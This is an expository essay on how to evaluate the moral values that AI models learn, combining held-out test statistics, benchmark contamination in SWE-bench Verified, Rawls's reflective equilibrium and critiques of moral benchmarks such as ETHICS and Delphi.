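# Evaluating learned AI values when no moral judgement serves as a final validation set

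## Held-out tests and reflective equilibrium

Companies that build AI systems mostly try to give them decent values through training. A model receives many examples of good and bad answers, or of situations with a moral verdict attached, and a training program adjusts it until its answers resemble the good ones or match the verdicts. To check the result, researchers give the model new cases and count how often its verdict matches the one people gave. Spam filters and image recognition are tested the same way, with the human verdicts taken as correct. But moral philosophers mostly use a method called reflective equilibrium, which allows a person to give up any moral verdict for a good enough reason. When a model disagrees with a human verdict, the human verdict may therefore turn out to be the mistake. This makes it hard to know how to test a model's learned values and how much to trust the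 result.

### Training, validation and test data

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain the basic procedure with a spam filter. The developer starts with a set of emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam". A label is the verdict attached to a case, and the model's answer counts as right when it matches the label. The developer needs the emails both to pick a good filter and to estimate how well it will do on future emails. Using the same emails for both makes the estimate too optimistic, because the filter that fits those emails best will also fit patterns that occur in them by chance. So developers fit the filter on one part of the emails, the training set, and keep the rest out of training as a held-out test set.

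Most projects need a third part, called a validation set, which developers use to choose between several models or several settings of one model. Choosing is a mild form of training, so the winner's score on the validation set also tends to be too high, and a fair estimate needs cases that played no part in the choice. In the Kaggle machine learning competitions that Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) analysed, entrants could check their progress against one held-out set each time they submitted, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking.

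Held-out tests are necessary because a model can memorise its training cases. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced every label in collections of images with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the pictures, and then trained ordinary neural networks on the result. The networks fitted the smaller collections perfectly. With a million images and 1,000 categories, a network still gave the assigned random label for 95.20% of its training cases. On new images such a network can only guess, so with ten categories it would be right about one time in ten.

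With the true labels restored, the same kind of network does well on both its training images and new ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) tries to explain this contrast. Training accuracy is high in both situations, so only a score on unseen cases distinguishes them. Likewise, it takes unseen cases to distinguish a model that has memorised ten thousand moral verdicts from one that has learned what the verdicts have in common.

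### What a test score guarantees

For a model that is fixed before anyone draws the test cases, each case works like the toss of a biased coin. The model gets it right with some unknown probability, its true accuracy, and the measured accuracy is the share of heads in n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far that share can stray. For n independent cases, the chance that measured accuracy is off by e or more is at most

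2·exp(−2ne²).

Setting this expression equal to δ, the risk one is willing to run, and solving for e gives the margin of error e = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives for held-out data. With 1,000 cases and a risk of 5%, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69; dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 cases therefore gets a range from 75.7% to 84.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so it is 13.6 points for 100 cases and still 1.4 for 10,000.

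These figures are conservative because the inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is. Someone who only wants to know that the error rate is not much *higher* than measured can use a one-sided version, which gives a margin of 3.9 points for 1,000 cases. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives it as a special case of a more general bound. Gorriz also gives a version that accounts for how much the results vary from case to case, which reduces the margin to a little under 2 points for a model that errs on 5% of 1,000 cases.

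The 5% risk applies to the procedure, not to any one result. Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds before the cases are drawn, and that an unrepresentative draw can still mislead. The guarantee is so useful because it requires no knowledge of how the model works. For very large neural networks, classical theory provides no useful guarantee from training data alone, but a test set still gives a reliable estimate if there are enough cases and nobody has looked at them while developing the model.

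Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the statistical conditions that the data must meet. Test cases must be drawn independently from a single source, which must also be the source of the future cases the score is meant to cover. A thousand rewordings of ten dilemmas carry little more information than the original ten, so counting them as a thousand independent cases overstates the sample size. The source can also change after the test. Grote and colleagues mention that as the COVID-19 virus mutated, many of the early symptoms stopped being good predictors. A diagnostic model with an excellent score on first-wave patients would have been less accurate on later patients than that score suggested.

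The model must also be independent of the test set. On a strict reading, this means developers can use a test set only once. Statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how reuse can affect error in theory. If k models are all chosen without looking at the n test cases, the error grows only like √(log k / n). If developers use earlier scores to choose later models, a simple strategy can inflate the result by as much as √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, that is roughly 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. The damage has usually been smaller than this worst case, and the same paper cites replication studies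 in which popular tests continued to support progress after years of reuse.

The labels must also be correct. This condition is easy to overlook because Hoeffding's inequality applies to how often the model's answers match the labels, whether or not the labels are true. Suppose the labels come from people who share a blind spot. A score of 80% on 1,000 cases is still good evidence that the model will match those people on about 76% to 84% of new cases, but it is evidence that the model is right that often only if we assume the people were right.

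Both of these last conditions failed recently in a test of programming skill. AI companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, to report their models' progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some of the tasks, so the models had seen parts of the test in training. Some of the labels, which for a programming problem are the automatic checks a solution has to pass, were also faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model did not reliably solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly checks that rejected working code. That is 82 problems, so about a sixth of the whole set was faulty even if the other 362 problems had no faults.

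The engineers could read a problem's requirements, see that a piece of code met them, and conclude that the check was wrong. It is less obvious what we could use to decide that a moral verdict was wrong.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman faced a similar difficulty in 1955 about the rules of logic. He thought that a rule of inference is justified if it fits the particular inferences people are willing to make, and that an inference is justified if it fits the rules. When the two clash, people amend a rule that leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they reject an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) describes how John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which made the name "reflective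 equilibrium" famous.

Rawls starts from considered judgements, which are moral judgements that a person makes confidently and calmly, knowing the relevant facts and having nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one or the other, and continues until they all fit together. "Reflective equilibrium" means both this method and its goal, a state in which judgements, principles and background theories agree. It is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, and many philosophers use it without saying so.

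Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe an invented woman, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that nobody should interfere with other people's economic choices unless those choices do harm, and that the state should tax people and companies to provide a good life for everyone. She considers the principle that resources should go wherever they produce the most total well-being. This fits her view of taxation, since she thinks the poor gain more from a transfer than the rich lose. But it would also allow the state to override desert and rights whenever doing so increased the total. Oona therefore keeps her first two judgements and rejects the principle.

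She turns to a rival principle close to Rawls's own, under which everyone should have fair access to social advantage and people keep what they deserve under rules that do the most for the worst-off. This principle requires a good start in life for everyone, but not a good life for somebody who could work and would rather surf. This time it conflicts with her judgement about taxation, which she is willing to change on reflection. She does not see why hard-working people should pay for the surfer, and she now thinks that taxes should cover education and healthcare, though she may have been quite confident of her old view when she began.

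This kind of change is a revision because Oona has a reason for it. If she had answered differently only because she was tired, or because the questions came in another order, the change would be noise. Her conclusion was also not settled in advance. Oona believes that everything people do has prior causes that rule out moral responsibility. If she had given that belief more weight, she could have dropped desert and rights and kept the first principle. Kauppinen and Hirvelä grant that those beliefs would have been coherent too.

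How much a person's judgements can change depends on the form of reflective equilibrium. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match the judgements she already has and smooths out a few irregularities among them. This resembles ordinary machine learning, where a developer fits a model to the labels and corrects occasional errors. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she considers a broad range of rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, economics or the nature of persons. One of those theories can change many judgements at once. For example, Rawls assumed that persons are fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between persons matter much less than that, and anyone he persuades has a reason to reconsider every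 case in which one person is harmed to benefit another.

Wide equilibrium, the version that Rawls and most of his successors recommend, leaves every judgement open to revision. Rawls regarded even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust as one of our "provisional fixed points", firm enough to test a principle against, though it could in theory be revised. Philosophers disagree about how much weight a judgement should get merely for being one of those we started with, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds wide agreement that later judgements can override initial ones. Some philosophers reject the method and hold that certain moral beliefs are self-evident. On their view, some moral labels might never need correcting.

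### Scoring against labels that may change

Suppose a researcher had built a moral test from Oona's considered judgements on the day before she began to reflect. One item describes the surfer, and a model gets a point for agreeing that the state owes him a good life. A week later Oona has changed her mind, and the same answer counts as wrong. The researcher may have used sound statistical methods, with a thousand independent cases that were kept out of the model's development. The 4.3-point margin of error still holds for the model's agreement with the judgements Oona held before she began to reflect.

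If wide reflective equilibrium is the right method, no collection of moral verdicts can be a *final* test set, meaning one whose labels no later finding could overturn. Researchers can use the labels as evidence now but may have to revise them later. This raises the questions of what a held-out score means when its labels may change after the test, and whether anyone can check that a model is learning well while the reflection is still going on. Waiting for the judgements people would hold at the end of reflection is not a promising plan, since Rawls himself doubted that anyone could ever finish considering all the principles and arguments the method calls for.

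## The argument that no moral judgement can be a final test

The case against final moral labels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every label in a moral test is somebody's moral judgement, at best a considered one.
2. People may later have good reason to give up any considered judgement, and a principle or theory that conflicts with it can supply the reason.
3. A test set is final only if nothing people learn later, including the theory under test, could overturn its labels.
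4. Therefore no moral judgement belongs in a final test set.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise seems true. Engineers could check a programming label against the written requirements of the problem, but there is no such document for checking a moral verdict. Some eighteenth-century philosophers thought people had a special faculty for grasping moral facts, which would have independently supported some verdicts. Modern defenders of reflective equilibrium reject that idea, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the method.

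The second premise comes from wide reflective equilibrium itself. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies the method to language models, accepts it too, treating even considered judgements as provisional starting points. The third premise defines "final", so it can hardly be false, but it leaves open whether a test must be final to be useful. An early paper by Rawls may help answer that question, because in it he tried to use moral judgements as data, much as a scientist would, while also letting theory correct them.

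### Rawls's data in 1951

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls compared ethics with inductive logic, which studies how strongly evidence supports a theory. Logicians try to find rules that account for the judgements of credibility that people make in science and daily life. Rawls wanted to do the same with moral judgements, so he had to decide whose judgements to collect and under what conditions.

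Rawls began by defining a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts, is willing to reconsider an opinion, and can weigh other people's interests as carefully as their own. He left the judge's moral principles out of this definition because he meant to count the agreement of competent judges as evidence for a principle. If nobody could be competent without accepting the principle, their agreement would not be evidence for it.

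The judgements then had to meet seven conditions. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and the judge must have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. The judge must also feel certain of the verdict, though Rawls distinguished feeling certain from having conclusive evidence.

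The sixth condition is stability, which requires that competent judges at other times and places have reached the same verdict on similar cases. If their verdicts change from one day to the next, or if they split evenly between yes, no and don't know, none of those verdicts counts. Rawls thought it unreasonable to trust a judgement on which competent people disagree. This condition removes a lot of noise, but also the controversial questions, which may be the ones people most want to test a theory or a model on. Rawls also admitted only real cases, which excludes trolley problems and other invented dilemmas. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, because all the judges may share a blind spot.

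Finally, the judge must not reach the judgement by consciously applying an ethical principle. The judge may think for a long time and may even use a common-sense rule, such as that people ought to keep promises, but may not work out the answer from a moral theory. Rawls wrote that "we cannot test a principle honestly" with judgements that people reached by applying it. If a utilitarian decides a thousand cases by adding up everyone's welfare, utilitarianism will match every verdict, but those matches will not support it. Machine learning researchers keep test cases out of training for much the same reason. Rawls's requirement is harder to enforce because he relied on the judges' introspection, and people can absorb a principle without noticing.

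### Four tests of a principle

Rawls next looked for an "explication" of these judgements, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdict in each case that the competent judges had reached without them. He wanted as few principles as possible, since a separate one for every case would achieve nothing. He then proposed four tests of whether such principles are justified.

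The first test is how well the principles account for the judgements already collected. This resembles accuracy on training data, because the theorist devised the principles to fit those judgements. Rawls expected individual quirks to cancel out over many judges and many cases. The second test is whether competent judges come to accept the principles freely, after open discussion and after comparing them with their own judgements.

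The third test is whether a principle can settle hard questions, both those people disagree about now and those that come up later, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable after discussion. Rawls's example was the long-running dispute about punishment. He compared this test to requiring a scientific theory to predict facts nobody yet knows.

It is the closest Rawls came to a held-out test, but in machine learning people normally label the test data without seeing the model's answers. Rawls's judges see the principle's answer, discuss it, and then decide whether they can accept it. On a disputed question, they have no earlier considered judgement to compare it with, because the stability condition excludes any verdict on which competent judges disagree. A persuasive argument for the principle could therefore help produce the verdict that counts in the principle's favour.

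Under Rawls's fourth test, a principle gains support when people give up judgements that conflict with it. For example, people often blame others for having a bad character, but they may also accept the rule that nobody deserves condemnation for traits they would have had even if they had chosen otherwise. Rawls observed that when someone points out the conflict, people frequently decide on reflection that the blame was mistaken and keep the rule, so the rule passes the test.

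The judgements used to test the principles are now being tested too. Suppose judges have given verdicts on 100 cases, and principle A matches 92 of them while principle B matches 94. After thinking about A, the judges decide that they were wrong in five of the eight cases where their verdicts did not match it. A now matches 97. If B matched the old verdicts in those five cases, it now matches only 89 and ranks below A, though neither principle has changed.

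Rawls did limit the power of principles to correct judgements. He wanted to compare judgements only with principles that had already passed the other three tests. He also hoped to find a separate explanation of the error, such as a false factual belief or an obvious bias, but he called such an explanation "desirable, although not essential". People could therefore reject a judgement merely because the principle felt right once they had seen it.

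Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium after Rawls, added a safeguard that the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the independence constraint. Background theories must support a principle on grounds that are at least partly independent of the judgements the principle is supposed to match. For example, a woman convinced that nobody should be very badly off might argue that people should be badly off only through their own free choices, and that nobody makes free choices. If her only ground for denying free choice is her original conviction, her theory adds no support to that conviction, however well her beliefs fit together.

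### How Rawls loosened the scheme

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), Rawls asked much less of a considered judgement. He no longer required that other competent judges agree, that the case be real, or that the judge avoid applying principles. He remarked that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the reader and the author count. In a 1974 essay he allowed considered judgements at every level of generality, including first principles, and it is hard to see how a first principle could be independent of ethical principles.

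A bigger change was in which judgements a theory has to match. In 1951 Rawls began with verdicts that people had reached without applying the principles he wanted to test. In the later book, the best account of someone's sense of justice is the one that fits her judgements after she has considered rival theories and changed her mind where she saw fit. Rawls still wrote of a "definite if limited class of facts" for checking principles, but by this he now meant considered judgements in reflective equilibrium. Correcting judgements in the light of theory, which had been one of four tests in 1951, became part of producing the data.

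Whether that is a problem depends on what we want to find out. In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Mikhail (2011) shows that Rawls used reflective equilibrium both to help justify principles of justice and to help describe a person's sense of justice, much as a linguist describes a speaker's grammar. Mikhail argues that the same principles could do both. Still, a person's revised judgements are the right data for learning what she is committed to on reflection, but her agreement with a principle after hearing the case for it is weaker evidence that the principle is correct than a verdict she gave beforehand.

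### Fixed points and foundations

A natural reply to the whole argument is that some moral judgements are not really open to revision. We could add the wrongness of slavery to Rawls's fixed point about racial discrimination. If we met a clever argument that slavery is sometimes just, most of us would conclude that one of its premises was false, even if we could not say which.

History still gives some reason for caution, since even a thinker as careful as Aristotle defended slavery. But we can explain how its defenders went wrong. Slave owners profited from slavery and rarely gave enslaved people a fair hearing, so their verdicts fail at least two of Rawls's conditions from 1951. Someone who wanted to reverse our view would have to find a comparable fault in our present judgement, and it is hard to imagine one.

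So a judgement may be revisable in principle and still very unlikely to change. The numbered argument requires only that judgements be revisable in principle, so it applies equally to the wrongness of slavery and to a hesitant verdict about how much a rich person ought to give to charity. Anyone who uses a moral test should treat these two judgements differently. How often people actually change their verdicts is an empirical question, and the answer could range from hardly ever for some labels to quite often for others.

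A test built only from fixed points would be nearly final, but it would not tell us much. Every serious moral theory now condemns slavery, so a test full of cases like this can expose a terrible theory but cannot help us choose between reasonable ones. Rawls said we have much less assurance about the right distribution of wealth and authority, and he hoped principles would provide guidance on these questions.

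Jeff McMahan gives moral intuitions a stronger role than Rawls did. In *Moral Intuition*, he considers someone who wants to think about abortion but distrusts her existing beliefs about it. These beliefs may come from a religious education she has since rejected, or her feminist sympathies may have made her insensitive to the status of the fetus. She can start instead from related beliefs in which she has more confidence. McMahan treats intuitions as foundations that can support other beliefs without first getting support from them. He also regards them as defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override them.

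His view is therefore no objection to the second premise. Calling a judgement a foundation describes where its support comes from, and it may lose that support later. A philosopher can think some moral beliefs are self-evident and still accept that people may be mistaken about which ones are. The argument fails only if some moral judgements are completely immune to revision and we can tell which. Rawls thought it very unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone would find principles compelling enough to override all our earlier judgements.

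### Fallible observations

Scientists also test theories with data they may later reject. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Einstein's theory of relativity gave most physicists a strong reason to doubt the measurement and prompted a search for a fault. The team later traced the error mainly to a badly connected cable, a fault that existed whatever anyone thought of relativity. Such errors do not make measurements useless for testing theories.

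A moral verdict can be good evidence even if the judge might later admit it was a mistake. Suppose two principles are equally plausible and disagree about a case, and a judge gets cases of this kind right 80% of the time. If she sides with the first principle, the odds in its favour become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If a second, equally reliable judge gives the same verdict, and her mistakes are independent of the first judge's, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

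But the calculation depends on the judges being right 80% of the time. If they are right only half the time, the odds stay at 1 to 1 no matter how many of them agree. We have some idea of why eyes and thermometers are reliable, but the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that nobody has a similar account for moral judgement. Defenders of the comparison may reply that it is too early to ask for one, or that we have no such account for mathematics or logic either. The second reply is only partly reassuring, since mathematicians agree about proofs far more than people agree about ethics.

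Ronald Dworkin doubted that the comparison with observation suits Rawls's method. Weissbord describes Dworkin's two models in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. On the "natural" model, intuitions are observations of a moral reality. Someone whose intuitions conflict should keep them all and trust that an explanation exists, so the model cannot justify dropping an intuition because it does not fit. Dworkin preferred a "constructive" model, in which a community builds a coherent public set of principles out of its convictions, whether or not they correspond to anything independent. On that model, a clash with a firm conviction shows that a principle does not fit what the community believes, but does not show whether the principle is false.

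Dworkin's objection to the natural model seems too strong. Physicists discarded the neutrino measurement, and they were right to do so once they could explain what had gone wrong. People who regard moral judgements as observations can likewise discard a judgement once they can explain what went wrong with it.

### Whether the starting judgements have any credibility

Some critics think it is far too generous to call moral judgements fallible evidence. In 1974 Peter Singer asked why we should not assume that our particular moral judgements come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped a group to survive. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a firm moral conviction is, by itself, no better than fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. In terms of the calculation above, they doubt anyone has shown that the judges do better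 than chance. If they are right, a high score on a moral test is evidence only of agreement with the people who supplied the labels.

Weissbord reports a related complaint from R. M. Hare, who thought it unsurprising that Rawls's theory fitted Rawls's intuitions, since Rawls would have changed the theory if it had not. A model's high score on its training data is unsurprising for the same reason, because the model was adjusted to fit that data.

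The general form of the objection, which Kauppinen and Hirvelä call "Garbage In, Garbage Out", is that the results of reflective equilibrium depend on the intuitions we start with. Factors unrelated to moral truth influence those intuitions, and beliefs that depend on such factors are not justified. For example, psychologists have found that the wording of a case, the order in which cases are presented and feelings of disgust can affect people's verdicts. Defenders reply that considered judgements are more careful than the quick reactions in many of these studies, but the existing evidence suggests that asking people to reflect first makes little difference.

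A better reply is that the critics need moral judgements too. Many people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one person and spares five. Singer suggested in 2005 that this is because our ancestors evolved in conditions where killing happened at close quarters, while diverting a trolley has been possible only for a century or two. He then said that the age of a method of killing has no moral importance. This is plausible, but it is a moral judgement. Evolution has also disposed us to think that pain is bad and that our children's survival is good, and few people would give up those beliefs on learning where they came from.

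Brandt hoped to avoid relying on moral intuitions by starting from the desires a person still has after the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. But the society that shaped our moral judgements also shaped our desires, as the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, and facts and logic alone cannot remove its influence. Singer proposed starting instead from the nearest thing we have to self-evident moral axioms, but this would not provide a neutral test either. If we derive the labels from an axiom, any theory that conflicts with the axiom will fail the test, whether or not the axiom is true.

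Brandt also complained that reflective equilibrium offers no rule for deciding whether a general principle or a particular judgement should be revised when the two conflict. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* answers that this complaint wrongly assumes we could decide without relying on judgement.

These replies make it hard to dismiss all moral judgements at once, but they do not show that any particular judgement is reliable. Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept that the starting judgements need some credibility of their own, because coherence alone cannot produce it. They think considered judgements may have it if people actually formed them in conditions that keep out the usual errors. But people can be wrong about whether those conditions were met. Someone who does not know that disgust is affecting her verdicts will go on trusting them, and may reach a coherent set of beliefs that she has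 no good reason to hold.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, says that reflective equilibrium is incompatible with the idea that we can pick out some class of judgements in advance as already justified on other grounds, and with the idea that we should leave out some class of considered judgements. The first idea would give us a final test set, and the second would leave us with no moral test. If Scanlon is right, the numbered argument is sound, but it shows only that moral tests are never final. A judgement can still count against a theory or a model, and it should count for more when we have better reason to think it reliable.

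When a theory or model fails such a test, people may change the label instead of the theory or model. The test keeps its value only if they have a reason for the change that does not depend on how appealing they find the theory or the model's answer, such as a factual mistake or a bias they would have recognised anyway. Rawls thought this kind of explanation desirable but not essential, though it is close to essential for anyone who wants to use moral judgements as a test.

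## What moral benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare models. Since 2020 they have built dozens of benchmarks for morality, and most of the labels come from people. A score measures how often a model agrees with those people. The score's usefulness depends on who they were, what the researchers asked them, and which answers the researchers kept.

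### How ETHICS and Delphi got their labels

ETHICS is probably the most cited moral benchmark. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, with more than 130,000 examples covering justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (well-being) and commonsense morality. The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to write most of the cases. For commonsense morality, a worker wrote one short story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled the stories, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at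 least 95% agreement.

"Aligning AI With Shared Human Values" describes its benchmark's task as predicting widespread moral judgements. To keep the cases clear-cut, it leaves out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. It labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have an excellent reason to do it.

The scoring rule differs between parts. In commonsense morality, a model gets a point for each story where it matches the label, so guessing earns 50%. Justice cases come in groups of four, such as two good and two bad reasons for treating someone differently, and a model gets a point only if it matches all four labels, so guessing earns about 6%. The best model in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 59.9% on justice. A model that matched 88% of the single labels would get about the same score if its mistakes were independent. ALBERT-xxlarge averaged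 71.0% over the five parts, and 47.9% on a harder set that the researchers had filtered to remove superficial clues.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements to give a verdict on any situation people typed in. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On examples outside its training data, it matched the crowd's verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model.

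Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what people think is right without settling whether they are correct. But they also call the training data a "moral textbook" and count an answer that matches people's judgements as the "correct judgment". They present Delphi as the bottom-up half of Rawls's method, in which the judgements come from a crowd and might later be corrected using theory.

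Rawls would have rejected most of this data because in 1951 he wanted judges who had looked carefully into a real conflict and given everyone concerned a chance to speak. A crowdworker labelling a one-line description can do very little of that. The agreement filter in ETHICS is closer to his requirement that judgements be stable, but like that requirement, it excludes controversial questions.

### What a matching answer shows

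If a model matches 95% of the commonsense labels in ETHICS on test cases that weren't in its training data, it has learned to predict which everyday acts most English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain consider clearly wrong. A model without this ability would be a terrible adviser. But ETHICS doesn't test whether a model cares about what people condemn, and a successful swindler can know what they condemn without caring.

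Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the commonsense test to Indian annotators, who matched 93.9% of the labels. The researchers took this as a sign of some disagreement between cultures, and hardly anyone would call the other 6.1% the annotators' mistakes. Most people would call it error if a model had scored 93.9%.

A high score on clear cases is also weak evidence of how a model handles contested ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas. The models matched human verdicts where people mostly agreed, but did not reflect the range of opinion where people were divided, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier tested models on about 1,000 Reddit posts that divided voters. Given one contested story and one clear one, their best model was less certain about the contested story only 69% of the time,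 where guessing would give 50%.

Even on clear cases, a model can match the labels without having learned much about morality. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) uses Moral Stories, a dataset also included in Delphi's training data. A classifier trained on Moral Stories had reached 99.8% accuracy. When Fitzgerald edited stories so that the right label changed, sometimes by altering only three to five words, accuracy fell to as low as 51%, about what guessing between the two labels would achieve. Fitzgerald chose the new labels, and some may be debatable, but a great many would have to be wrong to explain such a large drop.

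Some of the original ETHICS labels are also doubtful. For *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the benchmark's deontology, utilitarianism and virtue parts. Each utilitarianism item asks which of two situations is more pleasant, and they disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the pairs. They found that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts gave too little context for an answer. They also found that 18% of the deontology prompts tested knowledge of what is physically impossible rather than ethics.

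The samples are small. With 100 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 13.6 points, so the auditors might disagree with anywhere from about 5% to 33% of the utilitarianism labels. They regard their labels as more expert than the crowdworkers'. That is fair for questions about duties, but a philosophy degree doesn't help much in deciding which of two experiences is more pleasant. Where the two groups disagree, the pair may have no clear answer. A model that agreed with the auditors about every pair in their sample would score only 81% on the original labels, close to the 81.9% that the best model in 2020 scored on this part of the test.

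Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also question the test's validity, that is, whether it measures what its name suggests. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but only some of them think well-being consists of pleasure. A model could rank every pair correctly without accepting or even understanding utilitarianism. The deontology part has a similar problem. In its items, a model judges whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, or which duties come with a role, but rule utilitarians believe in duties too. They disagree with deontologists about where duties come from, which the items do not test.

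### Disagreement and aggregation

Most later tests follow the same pattern. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one ask for verdicts, and 52 compare the model with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowdworkers or experts. Only 28 test whether a model's answers are consistent, and only 10 test whether they are reasonable, meaning within an acceptable range even if they don't match a particular answer. These counts overlap. The count of 10 may be too high, since the survey says elsewhere that nobody has yet tackled this kind of reasonableness.

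Of the 69 papers, 37 use artificial dilemmas, 24 use staged everyday scenarios, and 14 use cases from real life. In nearly all of the cases, the writer has already picked out the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this worry. Models generally did better than non-expert people on standard short cases, but worse when the researchers mixed the relevant facts in with irrelevant ones.

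Snoswell and colleagues have a more basic objection to reference standards. They say reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral questions, so researchers must combine different verdicts into one label. Different methods of combining them give different labels, and the result may be incoherent.

For example, suppose three judges consider whether Ann wronged Ben by failing to help him move house. They agree that she wronged him if and only if she had promised to help and the promise was still binding. The first judge thinks that she made a binding promise and so wronged him. The second thinks that she promised but that Ben had released her. The third thinks that she never promised, though a promise would have been binding. By two votes to one on each question, the judges hold that Ann promised, that any promise was binding, and that she did not wrong Ben. These three majority labels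 contradict one another, even though each judge is consistent. A model that matched all three would score 100% while giving a set of answers that none of the judges would accept.

### Whether anyone can benchmark ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025; first circulated in 2022), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that an ethics benchmark is impossible. A benchmark needs correct answers, and they think correct answers in ethics require moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers have long disputed realism. Emotivists hold that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing a feeling, not stating a fact. Error theorists hold that moral claims try to state facts but are all false, because there are no objective values. On their argument, an ethics benchmark has nothing to measure if realism is false, and researchers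 are not justified in assuming that they are measuring ethics while we don't know whether it is.

Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Suppose a car company trains its system to choose as most players did and then advertises it as more ethical than its competitors' systems. The system would do what most players said they wanted, which may not be what it ought to do. Philosophers designed dilemmas like these to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so it is also odd to treat them as questions with a correct answer.

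One reply is that a model can learn to recognise unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that pictures of unicorns do exist, and that people agree about what a unicorn looks like. They accept that researchers could test a model on social conventions in the same way. They object to researchers measuring something like conventions and calling it ethics.

They also argue that, even if realism is true, no dataset can cover every kind of situation, and the rare ones may matter most. A test of 1,000 random cases has only about a 1% chance of including a situation that comes up once in 100,000, and a mistake in that situation may kill someone. This is a good reason to distrust a high score where rare errors are disastrous. But the same argument applies to medical diagnosis, which few people would say is impossible to benchmark.

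The first argument is more interesting, but the falsehood of moral realism doesn't by itself rule out correct answers. On Dworkin's constructive model of reflective equilibrium, a verdict can be mistaken because it conflicts with principles that a community accepts on reflection. A benchmark could test for such mistakes, though its answers would be correct only for that community.

LaCroix and Luccioni would probably accept this, because they propose that researchers stop talking about how ethical a system is and instead specify what its values are and whose they are. This would be a clear improvement, because people can check and argue about a claim like "matches 90% of the verdicts of British and North American crowdworkers" in a way they can't with "90% ethical". Researchers should also say when people held those values, since Oona's view of the surfer could change in a week. The proposal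 leaves open whether the values are any good, since someone could accurately measure a model's agreement with the values of slave owners in 1850.

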